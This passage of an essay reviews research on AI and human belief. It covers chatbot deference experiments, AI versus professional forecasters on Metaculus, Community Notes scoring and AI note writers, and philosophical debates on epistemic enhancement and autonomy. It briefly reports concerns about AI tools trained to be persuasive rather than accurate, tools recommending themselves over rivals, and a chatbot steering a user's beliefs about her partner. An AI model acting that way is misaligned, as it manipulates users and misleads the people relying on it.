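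How much participants changed their estimates depended on how sure they were at first. The AI labeled 83% of those who were over 21, and 30% of those who weren't, as "over 21," so by Bayes' rule that label should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. A participant who starts at 45% should move to about 69%, but participants in this range moved by only about eight points. Those who were almost certain that the person was under 21 moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%, while Bayes' rule would take them only to about 7%. That large jump may have been wise, because the calculation treats their first estimate as accurate, and people's extreme estimates are often overconfident.

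The researchers told half of the participants how often the AI was right, both overall and for each age group. This made almost no difference to how they used the AI, and their final estimates were no more accurate. Showing an accuracy figure next to an AI's advice may therefore do little to help people rely on it to the right extent.

People accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers to trick questions but largely ignored an AI that judged faces better than humans do. One likely reason is that the face-judging AI gave no explanation. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people gave up a confident right answer 42% of the time after a conversation but only 17% of the time after a bare message stating which answer was supposedly correct. Explanations could help people decide when to trust an AI, but in these experiments they also made false answers more convincing.

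### Forecasting with an assistant

An AI can't look up the answers to forecasting questions, because they aren't known yet. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes a trial in which 991 people answered six such questions with a language model to consult. One model had instructions to give advice like that of the best human forecasters. Another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. Both made people 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. Without one question that produced extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the first model and 29% with the overconfident one.

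The control group had a less advanced AI that gave no numerical predictions, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done without an AI. It is also puzzling that the bad adviser helped so much. It may have supplied useful background, or just a number to start from, but as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, the trial doesn't isolate the cause.

A smaller study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), looked at how people use AI when forecasting. It put 78 people in teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams access to one of four language models. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The study concluded that the people mattered more than the model's test scores. But only three or four teams on average had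 each model, too few to rule out a real difference between models. People also chose how to use the model, so if one way goes with better forecasts, that may only be because better forecasters prefer it.

### After the conversation ends

The trick questions, the physics questions and the photographs all had known answers, so those experiments measured accuracy. *Just the Facts* measured only how far belief in the theories fell, which is an improvement in accuracy only if the theories were false. Shaw and Nave also planted errors, as did Jones and colleagues, which let them measure people's scrutiny of the AI. Kovach and colleagues did not plant the AI's mistakes, but they recorded what people thought before and after the advice, which shows how far each recommendation moved them.

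None of these three studies later tested people on new questions without the AI. The two-month check in the 2024 conspiracy experiments tested whether one belief had stayed changed. The blood-cell experiment did take the AI away, but it had used the AI to teach people, not to answer their questions.

One finding suggests that the conversations affected more than the belief under discussion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when the AI argued against one conspiracy theory, people also believed less in others it hadn't mentioned. But when it argued for a theory, belief in the others rose too, so people may have become more or less suspicious in general without getting better at judging evidence. A follow-up could test this by asking the same people, some weeks later and without an AI, to judge a mix of real and invented conspiracies.

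## Tools in everyday use, and what people want from them

Outside the laboratory, people are not randomly assigned to use a tool, and there is seldom a set of correct answers to check their beliefs against. Observers can usually measure how accurate a forecast or fact-check is, or what people do after seeing it, such as whether they repost a message. But they have to infer whether anyone's beliefs have become more accurate.

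### How forecasting platforms score people

Metaculus is a website where anyone can give probabilities for future events. Its scores are versions of the logarithmic score described earlier. One of them, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls the baseline score, compares a forecaster with someone who always says 50%. If p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then on a yes-or-no question

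baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A forecaster who gave the outcome a 50% chance gets 0 points, one who gave it 80% gets 68, and one who gave it 20% loses 132. The peer score instead compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question, so choosing easy questions gives no advantage.

Metaculus averages these scores over the life of a question. Suppose someone ignores a five-day question on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it there on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. If the event happens, their baseline scores for the five days are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, an average of 27. Forecasting early raises the average score, as long as the forecast is better than a coin toss.

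A forecaster can score fairly well on Metaculus without good judgment by copying the published median of all the forecasts on a question. That median is more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it, so many tournaments hide it at first. Forecasts from that period are the best evidence of whether people's own judgment is improving, but their average accuracy could also rise just because the worst forecasters had given up.

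### Professionals and bots in 2026

Metaculus also runs contests between two teams, one of ten professional forecasters and one of the ten best AI bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, averaged over the questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for six seasons. The last column of the table converts each score to the probability the professionals would have given to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question if the bots had given it 50%.

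| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Professionals' probability if the bots said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but a contest of this size can't detect a small difference between the teams. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The best individual forecasters are still human, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

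The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a separate benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, and its claim that Metaculus's professionals have won every contest "by a large margin" is no longer true. Its point that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is stronger. The spring questions all had answers within about five months, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade.

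These contests show that the tool has improved, but a person's beliefs become more accurate only if they read the forecast and give it roughly the weight it deserves.

### Do forecasts change decisions?

The evidence that forecasts help people make better decisions is mostly anecdotal. In a clear example from the online discussion *When has forecasting been useful for you*, one person describes moving from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022, eleven days before Russia's full-scale invasion, entirely because of a prediction thread and Metaculus's estimates. But people who moved unnecessarily because of a forecast have less reason to tell their story, so such stories can't show how often forecasts help.

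Other accounts are discouraging. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a project that took forecasts to officials who hadn't asked for them. The forecasters found that officials needed a lot of guidance and a personal relationship they could trust. Spending hours helping to write questions and then finding the answers useless could put an official off forecasting. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* says that even in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, many people enjoy reading forecasts but few use them to change their decisions.

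A ministry could test this fairly cheaply by giving a random half of its analysts a set of forecasts, asking every analyst for their own probabilities, and comparing the two groups' Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

People who read forecasts have usually looked for them, while Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), reaches people who weren't looking for fact-checks. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note to everyone if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

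Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the method. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, both on a scale that the software works out from past disagreements and that turns out to match left and right in politics. If raters on the left like a note and raters on the right don't, the software gives the note a left-wing f_n, the product f_u × f_n accounts for the split, and i_n stays low. If both sides like the note, viewpoint doesn't explain the ratings, so i_n rises. X publishes a note when i_n reaches 0.40, f_n lies between −0.5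 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

The software also treats every new note as if it already had about nine ratings of zero. If k people rate a note, and their ratings are on average r higher than the rest of the formula predicts, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 9).

A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. This requirement stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds up good ones. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only this test, and found that a third would have passed if they had kept getting similar ratings. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

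The method selects for agreement, and people on both sides can agree on something false. The limited evidence on accuracy is favorable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system, cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Raters can find authoritative sources on vaccines, though, and notes about a war that has just begun may be less accurate.

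### What a note does

Notes reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found a 62% reduction and that authors became more likely to delete the post. Because posts are shared less as they age, simply comparing reposts before and after a note would count a decline that would have happened anyway as an effect of the note. Researchers therefore need to compare posts that have notes with similar posts that don't.

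The overall effect is much smaller because most proposed notes are never published and the rest come late. According to Laprevotte, X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time a note appeared. If a note then halves the remaining spread, it prevents about 10% of the total. X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one, so the reduction across all these posts would be about 1%, assuming that they were equally popular. This fits the finding, which Laprevotte also cites, that the programme's gradual introduction did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

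Fewer reposts mean that other people see less misinformation, but those who read the note may not have changed their minds. Some may still believe the post and not share it because the note would embarrass them. Miller and colleagues also mention a study in which people trusted fact-checks more when a note explained the problem than when a label just called the post misleading, but trusting a correction isn't the same as having accurate beliefs. X could measure how notes affect belief by hiding them from a random sample of readers and asking both groups how likely the claim is to be true.

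### Notes written by AI

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. Miller and colleagues' own team runs the largest, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had no human-written proposal.

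Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the number of notes published each day by 86% in a year. AI probably did cause much of the increase, but Laprevotte points out that X also added a second scoring model in late 2025. That model allows notes to be published with fewer ratings, which could have increased the total without any AI.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. X published 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes, but this difference doesn't show that people wrote better notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the formula penalises notes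 with few ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The advantage was small, and people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. Raters could also see which notes came from an AI, so their opinion of AI may have affected the result.

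Even the corrected comparison measures what raters like. Raters praised the sources and neutral language of AI notes more often than those of human notes. But among ratings that were at least partly unfavourable, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%). They also said more often that the AI notes weren't needed, typically because the AI had corrected a joke. The Community Writer's developers train it on notes that people have found helpful, which is sensible as long as those notes are true, but if raters share a blind spot, the AI will learn it too.

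### Asking a chatbot

Many people on X ask the platform's chatbot about a post instead of relying on volunteer note writers, with messages such as "@grok is this true?" X treats these messages as a sign that the post may need a note. A post can enter the largest feed X gives to AI writers after one such sign, and that feed held about 24,000 posts a day in June 2026. Some people also use Grok's answers as evidence, and 2.6% of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's data cited Grok.

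The number of people asking doesn't show how often the answers are right. A single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough either, because the share of verdicts that are wrong depends on the base rate, as with the virus test. If only one in ten of the claims people ask about is false, a chatbot that judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly will be wrong in half of its "false" verdicts. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both error rates on the posts people ask about. It also needs to test what users believe afterwards, because cognitive surrender would lead them to accept the chatbot's mistakes.

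### Building the tools and getting people to use them

Some developers want to go well beyond checking single posts. In the October 2025 talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the head of Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching scientific papers, describes several possibilities. A label next to each person on social media could summarise how truthful they had been in, say, 300 checked claims. An AI mediator could talk to every member of a group at the same time and help them reach a decision, so that the loudest people didn't get their way. Elicit's prototype takes a question, such as what would happen if California tried to secede, and lists possible outcomes with probabilities and supporting quotations.

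The Future of Life Foundation supports many projects of this sort through a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Oly Sourbut, a researcher there, discusses them in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better*, including the worry that people's own skills will atrophy. The examples in the Elicit talk show what software can do, but they don't compare the judgments of people with and without it. A claim of epistemic enhancement would require that comparison.

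In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argued that epistemic tools will soon be easy to build. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was weak AI models. Forethought thinks the bigger obstacle now is that too few people have worked on developing the tools. AI is taking over more of that work, so Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will soon be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining difficulties will be getting people to trust the right tools and checking that the tools are accurate on questions whose answers nobody can easily look up.

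Forethought is particularly worried about two outcomes. Developers who lack a good test of truth might unknowingly train tools to be persuasive or satisfying rather than accurate. People might also come to trust an early, mediocre tool and stick with it, perhaps because it recommends itself over its rivals. Both risks are smaller for forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect and audit these tools, and it wants early versions in use soon where adoption is the main obstacle.

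Community Notes has already gone through a small version of this change. In the Elicit talk, a main constraint was that people had to write the notes. A year later, with AI writing so many of them, Laprevotte called selecting notes the main bottleneck, and Miller and colleagues were designing their software to save raters' time. For forecasting, adoption already looks like a problem. The forecasts are good and often free, yet the officials in the Czech project needed persuading to use them. Community Notes may be easier to adopt because it shows corrections to people who didn't ask for them.

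### What people say they want

Surveys might show whether people would ask for help with their beliefs. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. People were much more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they were. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental traits, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. The concern people mentioned most often was authenticity.

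On this evidence, people would probably be fairly relaxed about ordinary cognitive enhancement. Their view of epistemic enhancement is harder to predict, because the 19 traits on the list don't include open-mindedness, good judgment or freedom from bias. A pill that made someone weigh evidence more fairly could affect both their sense of probability, which they might see as a skill like mathematics, and their political convictions, which they might see as part of who they are.

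People's answers also depend on how the question is framed. When Riis and colleagues used advertising slogans that presented a drug as enabling a person's real self, instead of enhancing it, people no longer preferred to change only the less fundamental traits. Moral approval of an enhancement predicted whether people wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

Later work suggests that people often judge enhancement drugs on mistaken assumptions. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (Caviola and Faber, 2015) reviews the evidence and concludes that methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine are no more effective than exercise, sleep or computer training. The surveys it cites found that the public overestimates the drugs' effects and disapproves of them, often because they seem unfair in competition, though the paper points out that hardly anyone would mind if a rival for a job went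 for a run before the interview. If people learned how modest the drugs' effects are, they might object to them less, but they might also lose interest in them.

People probably want their own biases corrected less than they want other people's corrected. The bias blind spot is one reason to expect this, since people who think they are less biased than average will see less need for correction. Research cited by Laprevotte fits this pattern, showing that Community Notes contributors disproportionately flag and rate posts they disagree with.

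Asking people whether they want their biases corrected would reveal little about demand, because almost nobody will tell a researcher that they would rather stay biased. Offering them a free course and counting who finishes it would be more informative. Comparing the people who took the course with those who didn't wouldn't show whether it works, because those who signed up would probably be more open-minded to begin with, and might reason better a year later even if the course had taught them nothing. To find out, the organisers would have to give places at random to half the applicants, then test every applicant.

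## Whether more accurate belief is worth pursuing

Someone might reasonably turn down a free course in better judgment because they think some of their mistaken beliefs make life better, or because they prefer to work things out in their own way. The argument for persuading them to take it anyway is often that other people have to live with the decisions that voters, jurors and officials make.

### False beliefs that help

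Taylor and Brown's *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) is the best-known argument that some errors are good for people. They argued that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events, and are too optimistic about their future. In their view, these illusions make people happier, more caring and more productive. If they are right, a treatment that gave someone an accurate view of themselves could leave them worse off.

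The evidence was weaker than it looked, because many of the studies compared people with an average rather than with the truth. If 90 out of 100 drivers say they drive better than the typical driver, at least 40 of them must be wrong, but up to 50 may be right, and the happiest drivers could be among those 50. Colvin and Block raised this kind of objection in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994). Robins and Beer (2001), in *Positive Illusions About the Self*, used a better benchmark, comparing students' opinions of their academic ability with their grades and test scores. Students who overrated themselves started college feeling good, but their self-esteem and well-being declined over the following years, and they did not get better grades. People who overrate themselves do still tend to report greater well-being, though happiness may cause the overrating as much as result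 from it.

Even if some illusions help, people need accurate beliefs to tell the safe ones, such as overrating their singing at a party, from those that can be fatal, such as overrating their driving on an icy road. Accurate beliefs also need not destroy motivation. Someone who knows that a new business has only a 10% chance of succeeding can still have good reason to start it, if success would be valuable enough and failure would not ruin them.

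In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), Lisa Bortolotti defends some false beliefs because they help people to know more. She calls an irrational belief epistemically innocent if it brings a significant epistemic benefit that the person could not easily have got from a less irrational one. For example, a man with dementia may get several details wrong when he tells the story of his wedding, but telling it helps him remember much that is true about his life, and he may have no more accurate version to tell. Another example is confabulation, in which people sincerely give a false explanation of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers tended to pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, then said that it was better made. Bortolotti thinks that even a mistaken explanation can prompt people to reflect on their preferences and discuss them with others.

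Bortolotti doesn't say that such beliefs are justified, and defends them only when nothing better is available. If a device could restore the man's accurate memories of his wedding, the distorted story would no longer be innocent. The argument is a good reason to be careful about removing false beliefs without replacing them. A crude treatment that erased every doubtful memory would reduce the man's errors but leave him with hardly any memory of his past.

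### Achievements made too easy

An enhancement might give people true beliefs and still make those beliefs less worth having. Carter and Pritchard have to take this worry seriously because they think cognitive enhancement aims at achievement. They find versions of it in three critics. Leon Kass fears that drugs would separate performance from effort and make achievements trivial. Michael Sandel says that when an athlete relies on drugs, admiration shifts from the player to the pharmacist. John Harris, borrowing from Milton, values the "freedom to fall" and thinks standing firm is worthless without it.

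Carter and Pritchard illustrate the worry with a cheat code for a difficult computer game. The code removes every obstacle, so the player can hardly lose and nobody has much reason to care about the win. They accept the general point and distinguish weak achievements from strong ones, which are worth more. Raising one's arm is usually a weak achievement because it takes neither great skill nor overcoming a serious obstacle, but it becomes a strong one if someone is holding the arm down.

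Their main reply is that enhancement rarely lets people skip the work. A tired mathematician who takes modafinil still has to solve the problem herself. People who find their usual puzzles easier may also move on to harder ones, making their achievements at least as great as before.

The prediction that people will move on to harder puzzles won't be true of everyone, since some will use the time they save to watch television. But the objection matters less for beliefs than for mountaineering or chess, where the difficulty is much of the point. A patient who asks whether a lump is cancerous wants the right answer, and would be glad if a machine made it easy to find. If the critics are right, enhancement takes something away from activities that people pursue for the challenge, but people can do those activities without it.

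### Directing one's own thinking

A device can take over the direction of someone's thinking even if it leaves their achievements intact. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, asks when this happens. Carter understands intellectual autonomy as directing one's own thinking. A person who refused all help would know very little, so autonomy must allow some reliance on others. Carter thinks people should rely on others and on technology up to the point where they would no longer direct their own thinking.

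Whether a drug threatens a person's autonomy does not depend simply on whether it is a therapy or an enhancement. Xanax, a therapeutic drug, can help anxious people concentrate, but it can also cause memory loss that they fail to notice. Donepezil, which slows the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, seems to protect a patient's autonomy, while a healthy person who takes modafinil seems to hand over some control to the drug. Carter argues that these two drugs differ because modafinil changes how a person thinks in ways they may not yet understand, whereas donepezil mostly prevents change.

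Carter's test is whether the drug or device has become a properly integrated part of the person's thinking. It has to be available whenever the person needs it, as their own memory is, and they have to trust it by default, without checking each result. They also have to take what Carter calls cognitive ownership of it, which means knowing roughly what it does and having good grounds for thinking it reliable.

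Three examples show how ownership can fail. The philosopher Michael Lynch imagines a society whose members have used brain implants to look things up for generations and can no longer find anything out in other ways. They trust the implants, but their only evidence that the implants are reliable comes from the implants themselves. In the second example, someone looking for something to do in a new town picks from an app's five suggestions and thinks the choice reflects their own preferences, although the app's designers decided what would be on the list. In the third, someone takes a drug that makes them more curious or confident. People tend to regard feelings they approve of as part of their true self, so they may mistake the drug's influence for their own character.

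In each case, Carter would restore autonomy without removing the technology. The people with implants could keep using other ways of finding things out and check the implants against them. The app's user could learn how menus steer choices, and the person on the drug could track its effects over time. After a few months, a careful modafinil user may know when the drug improves their work and when it only makes them feel productive.

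This standard is sensible but hard for chatbot users to meet. In a study by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback found an unreliable AI about as persuasive as a reliable one. Such users easily meet Carter's first two conditions, because the chatbot is always available and they trust it by default, but they can't meet the third without some way of learning when the chatbot was wrong.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how this kind of dependence might develop. They say a person offloads a belief onto an AI when they adopt the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, reason or act on it, and keep doing so in later situations. For example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her word a message to her partner. The chatbot improves the wording, which is ordinary help with a task, but also suggests that her partner has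 been inconsiderate. She starts an argument on that basis, and months later she still interprets his behaviour as disrespect. The belief may also have affected her other beliefs, such as whether he ever took the relationship seriously.

Guingrich and colleagues contrast belief offloading with delegation, in which a person asks an AI to collect the arguments for and against a policy but decides for themselves. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how common belief offloading is. Their conditions are also very broad. A pupil who learns from a teacher that smoking causes cancer, refuses cigarettes and still believes it at forty would meet all three if the teacher were an AI. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI composes a view the person would not have produced alone, but the same is true of most good teachers. Carter's ownership condition helps here. The woman has a problem if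 she has no good grounds for trusting a chatbot's opinion of a man when its only information about him comes from her complaints.

### Limiting inquiry for the inquirer's own good

People who overrate their own judgment won't always choose the help that would make them more accurate. Ahlstrom therefore defends epistemic paternalism, which means restricting how people inquire, without asking their consent, in order to improve their beliefs. Courts already do this when judges keep evidence about a defendant's character from jurors who might give it too much weight.

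Ahlstrom would go further and require doctors to use proven statistical rules for diagnosis, because experts override such rules too readily. The standard example is a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that the person has broken a leg should ignore the formula, but experts think they have found such exceptions far more often than they have. In one study, the financial analysts who were most confident in their forecasts were more likely to depart from a reliable model. Incentives for accuracy did not correct the overconfidence. Intensive feedback helped, but Ahlstrom doubts it is practical on a large scale.

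With the Ottawa Ankle Rule, for example, a doctor can decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray by answering at most three questions. The rule misses very few fractures and can cut ankle X-rays by up to 36%. In a 2001 survey, 96% of American emergency physicians knew the rule, but 67% used it only sometimes or never. Ahlstrom thinks hospitals should require rules like this unless the cost of introducing them clearly outweighs the benefit.

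One objection to requiring doctors to use the rule is that a few of them may judge better without it. Ahlstrom replies that the requirement only has to improve accuracy across the whole group. Another objection is that paternalism fails to respect people as independent thinkers. Ahlstrom answers that patients deserve the most accurate diagnosis available, even if it comes from adding up a few numbers.

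That answer is convincing for ankle injuries, but it relies on the interests of patients. Hospitals routinely restrict what doctors may do to protect someone else, and this doesn't establish that anyone may restrict a private citizen's reading for that citizen's own benefit. The regulators who chose the compulsory methods would also presumably be biased and overconfident, since Ahlstrom's evidence suggests that nearly everyone is. A mandate is much safer when outsiders can measure its results, as they can with missed fractures, than when a ministry decides which news sources are reliable.

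Ahlstrom also wants officials to use prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, instead of group discussion when only a minority is well informed. In discussion, a piece of information has more influence the more members already know it, so a few experts can easily lose the argument. In a market, they can have more influence by betting more than everyone else. On the 1992 Iowa Electronic Markets, traders who actively set prices had an average error rate of 8%, compared with 47% for those who mostly accepted other people's prices.

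But people often think that discussion is what makes a policy legitimate. Ahlstrom replies that citizens can settle questions of basic justice by discussion and use the market to predict a policy's effects. This division is useful, but the two tasks overlap because someone has to decide which effects are worth betting on. A parent whose child loses a school place because of a market price has also been given no explanation that they could dispute.

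### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

Danaher thinks that epistemic enhancement could give people both better decisions and explanations they can follow. Vedder and Klaming had argued that stimulating eyewitnesses would serve the common good by helping courts to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Danaher agrees with the conclusion but offers a broader argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

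1. Everyone has an interest in living under legitimate procedures, because courts and legislatures can force people to do things.
2. Legitimacy depends partly on whether a procedure tends to reach correct results, and partly on whether it respects people as participants, by hearing them and giving them reasons they can understand.
3. People who are better at acquiring and using knowledge make correct results more likely, and can also participate more fully.
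4. Everyone therefore has an interest in epistemic enhancement, provided that it works.

The second premise combines two views of why democratic voting and debate are valuable. One is that they lead to good answers, and the other is that they treat citizens as equals who can think for themselves. Danaher doesn't need to choose between these views, because enhancement would help on either.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports the claim about correct results. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If an enhancement raises each person's chance to 60%, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a small improvement in individuals can produce a large one in the group.

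Danaher illustrates participation with a borrowed example in which a government bans private schools and makes parents use the nearest public one. Some parents can no longer send their children where they would like, so the government owes them an explanation. Publishing its reasons won't be enough if they lie in long technical reports that few parents can follow. Parents who could take in more information, with less bias, would be better able to accept the policy or argue against it.

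Danaher suggests that enhancement may be necessary as well as desirable, because of the threat of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If political questions have correct answers and some people are better at finding them, there is an apparent reason to put those people in charge. The philosopher David Estlund objects that other citizens could never be sure who the real experts were, and are owed reasons they can understand. But if the reasons are too complicated, most people will either resist the decision or defer to the experts.

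Danaher thinks this is already happening in courtrooms. A trial's outcome may depend on DNA analysis or a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The expert may be biased, but the judge and jury lack the knowledge to detect it and tend to defer, so much of the power to decide passes to someone who was only meant to give evidence. American courts try to prevent this by asking judges to check whether scientific evidence is reliable, for example by considering its error rate and whether it has passed peer review. Judges need a lot of training to do this well, and Danaher hopes enhancement could speed it up. Enhancing judges alone would just create another elite, so jurors, lawyers and the parties to the case would need it too.

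The third premise is the weakest, because it depends on technology that nobody has yet. Danaher mentions stimulants and brain stimulation as candidates, but trials so far give little reason to expect either to help a juror evaluate DNA evidence. If scientists took the same drugs, they might stay as far ahead of jurors as before. An AI assistant looks more promising. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that an AI could explain a doctor's or lawyer's jargon, check the advice for conflicts of interest and propose questions to ask. The layperson would then depend less on the expert and more on the company that built the assistant.

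### Surveillance, self-worth and coercion

Michael Hauskeller argues against Vedder and Klaming that a shared interest in convicting criminals doesn't justify everything that serves it. Constant surveillance and brutal interrogation would also convict more criminals, but most people would hate to live under them. Danaher replies that these methods give the authorities more information and power than the people they watch or question have, whereas widespread enhancement would narrow such gaps.

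The reply identifies only one of the things wrong with surveillance. If every citizen could watch every other citizen all the time, nobody would have an advantage, but most people would still want their privacy back. A device that made everyone's memories easier to retrieve could raise the same problem. Danaher's answer also works only if enhancement is widespread. In Vedder and Klaming's story, the police use the coil on one witness, which gives them more information without making anyone else better able to challenge it.

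Other critics worry about self-worth. If society improves people's minds to get better verdicts, those people may come to see themselves as parts of a machine. Danaher concedes that this worry might defeat an argument based only on better results, but adds that enhancement would also help people understand decisions and make their voices heard. That is a good answer for a juror who can now follow the evidence, but it is less comforting to an eyewitness, whose brain the court treats as a source of information.

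The last worry is coercion. Vedder and Klaming would let witnesses refuse, but refusing might count as obstructing justice, and a witness who could save an innocent defendant would feel strong pressure to agree. Danaher would exempt refusals from the law on obstruction. He also points out that societies already compel children to attend school and adults to serve on juries. His more ambitious reply relies on defining coercion as a credible threat to make someone worse off unless they do something they would not otherwise have done. A robber who demands money at gunpoint fits this definition. Danaher thinks enhancement is like a company selling a dying patient a life-saving drug, which is not coercive because the offer leaves the patient no worse off.

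That may be true of the first person to get the offer, but it becomes less true as more people accept. Courts today listen to witnesses with ordinary memories. Once most witnesses have had the treatment, a lawyer can ask one who refused it what she is trying to hide. She is then worse off than before the technology existed, even though nobody has threatened her.

### When individual error helps the group

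Danaher assumes that people who are better at forming accurate beliefs make better groups. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that this isn't always true. In computer simulations of a model proposed by two economists, a community of scientists could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results.

A small example with three doctors shows why. An old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures 60%, but the doctors know only that it cures either 60% or 40%. In each round, every doctor treats ten patients with whichever treatment they think is better, then updates their credence by Bayes' rule. Each cure with the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Asha and Carla begin by trying the new treatment. Bruno prefers the old one, so the doctors learn nothing new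 from his results. Asha has bad luck and cures only two patients.

| Doctor | Credence in the new treatment at first | Patients cured with it | Credence if all three share results | Credence if Asha and Carla share only with Bruno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 60% | 2 of 10 | 23% | 12% |
| Bruno | 40% | none treated | 12% | 12% |
| Carla | 70% | 6 of 10 | 32% | 84% |

If all three share everything, they all end up below 50% and go back to the old treatment. Nobody collects more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If Asha and Carla don't hear from each other, Carla keeps using the new treatment. If she cures six out of ten patients in every later round, her results convince Bruno after three more rounds, and his convince Asha after another three.

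During the delay, Asha's and Bruno's patients get the worse treatment. Zollman found a consistent trade-off between a community's reliability and its speed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers in the model and found that sharing less helps only under some conditions, mainly when the problem is hard because the options are very similar or evidence is scarce. With more doctors or more patients, one run of bad luck matters less and the doctors can safely share everything, but real communities seldom know which situation they are in.

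A more dependable lesson is that a group should keep several options open for a while before it settles on one. Jingyi Wu found another way to do this in simulations. Agents who copied any solution better than their own could end up ahead of agents who always copied the best one available, because they explored more possibilities first. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that mechanisms that maintain variety do harm when they delay agreement on a good theory.

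None of the three doctors reasons badly, but bad reasoning could have had the same effect. If Carla had been overconfident and started at 95%, she would still have been at 79% after hearing everyone's results, and would have kept using the new treatment. Paul Smart's *Mandevillian Intelligence* (2018) uses the term for cases where the cognitive failings of a group's members help the group succeed. The name comes from Bernard Mandeville, who argued in the eighteenth century that private vices could bring public benefits. Stubbornness, for example, can keep people working on an unpopular theory until better evidence arrives.

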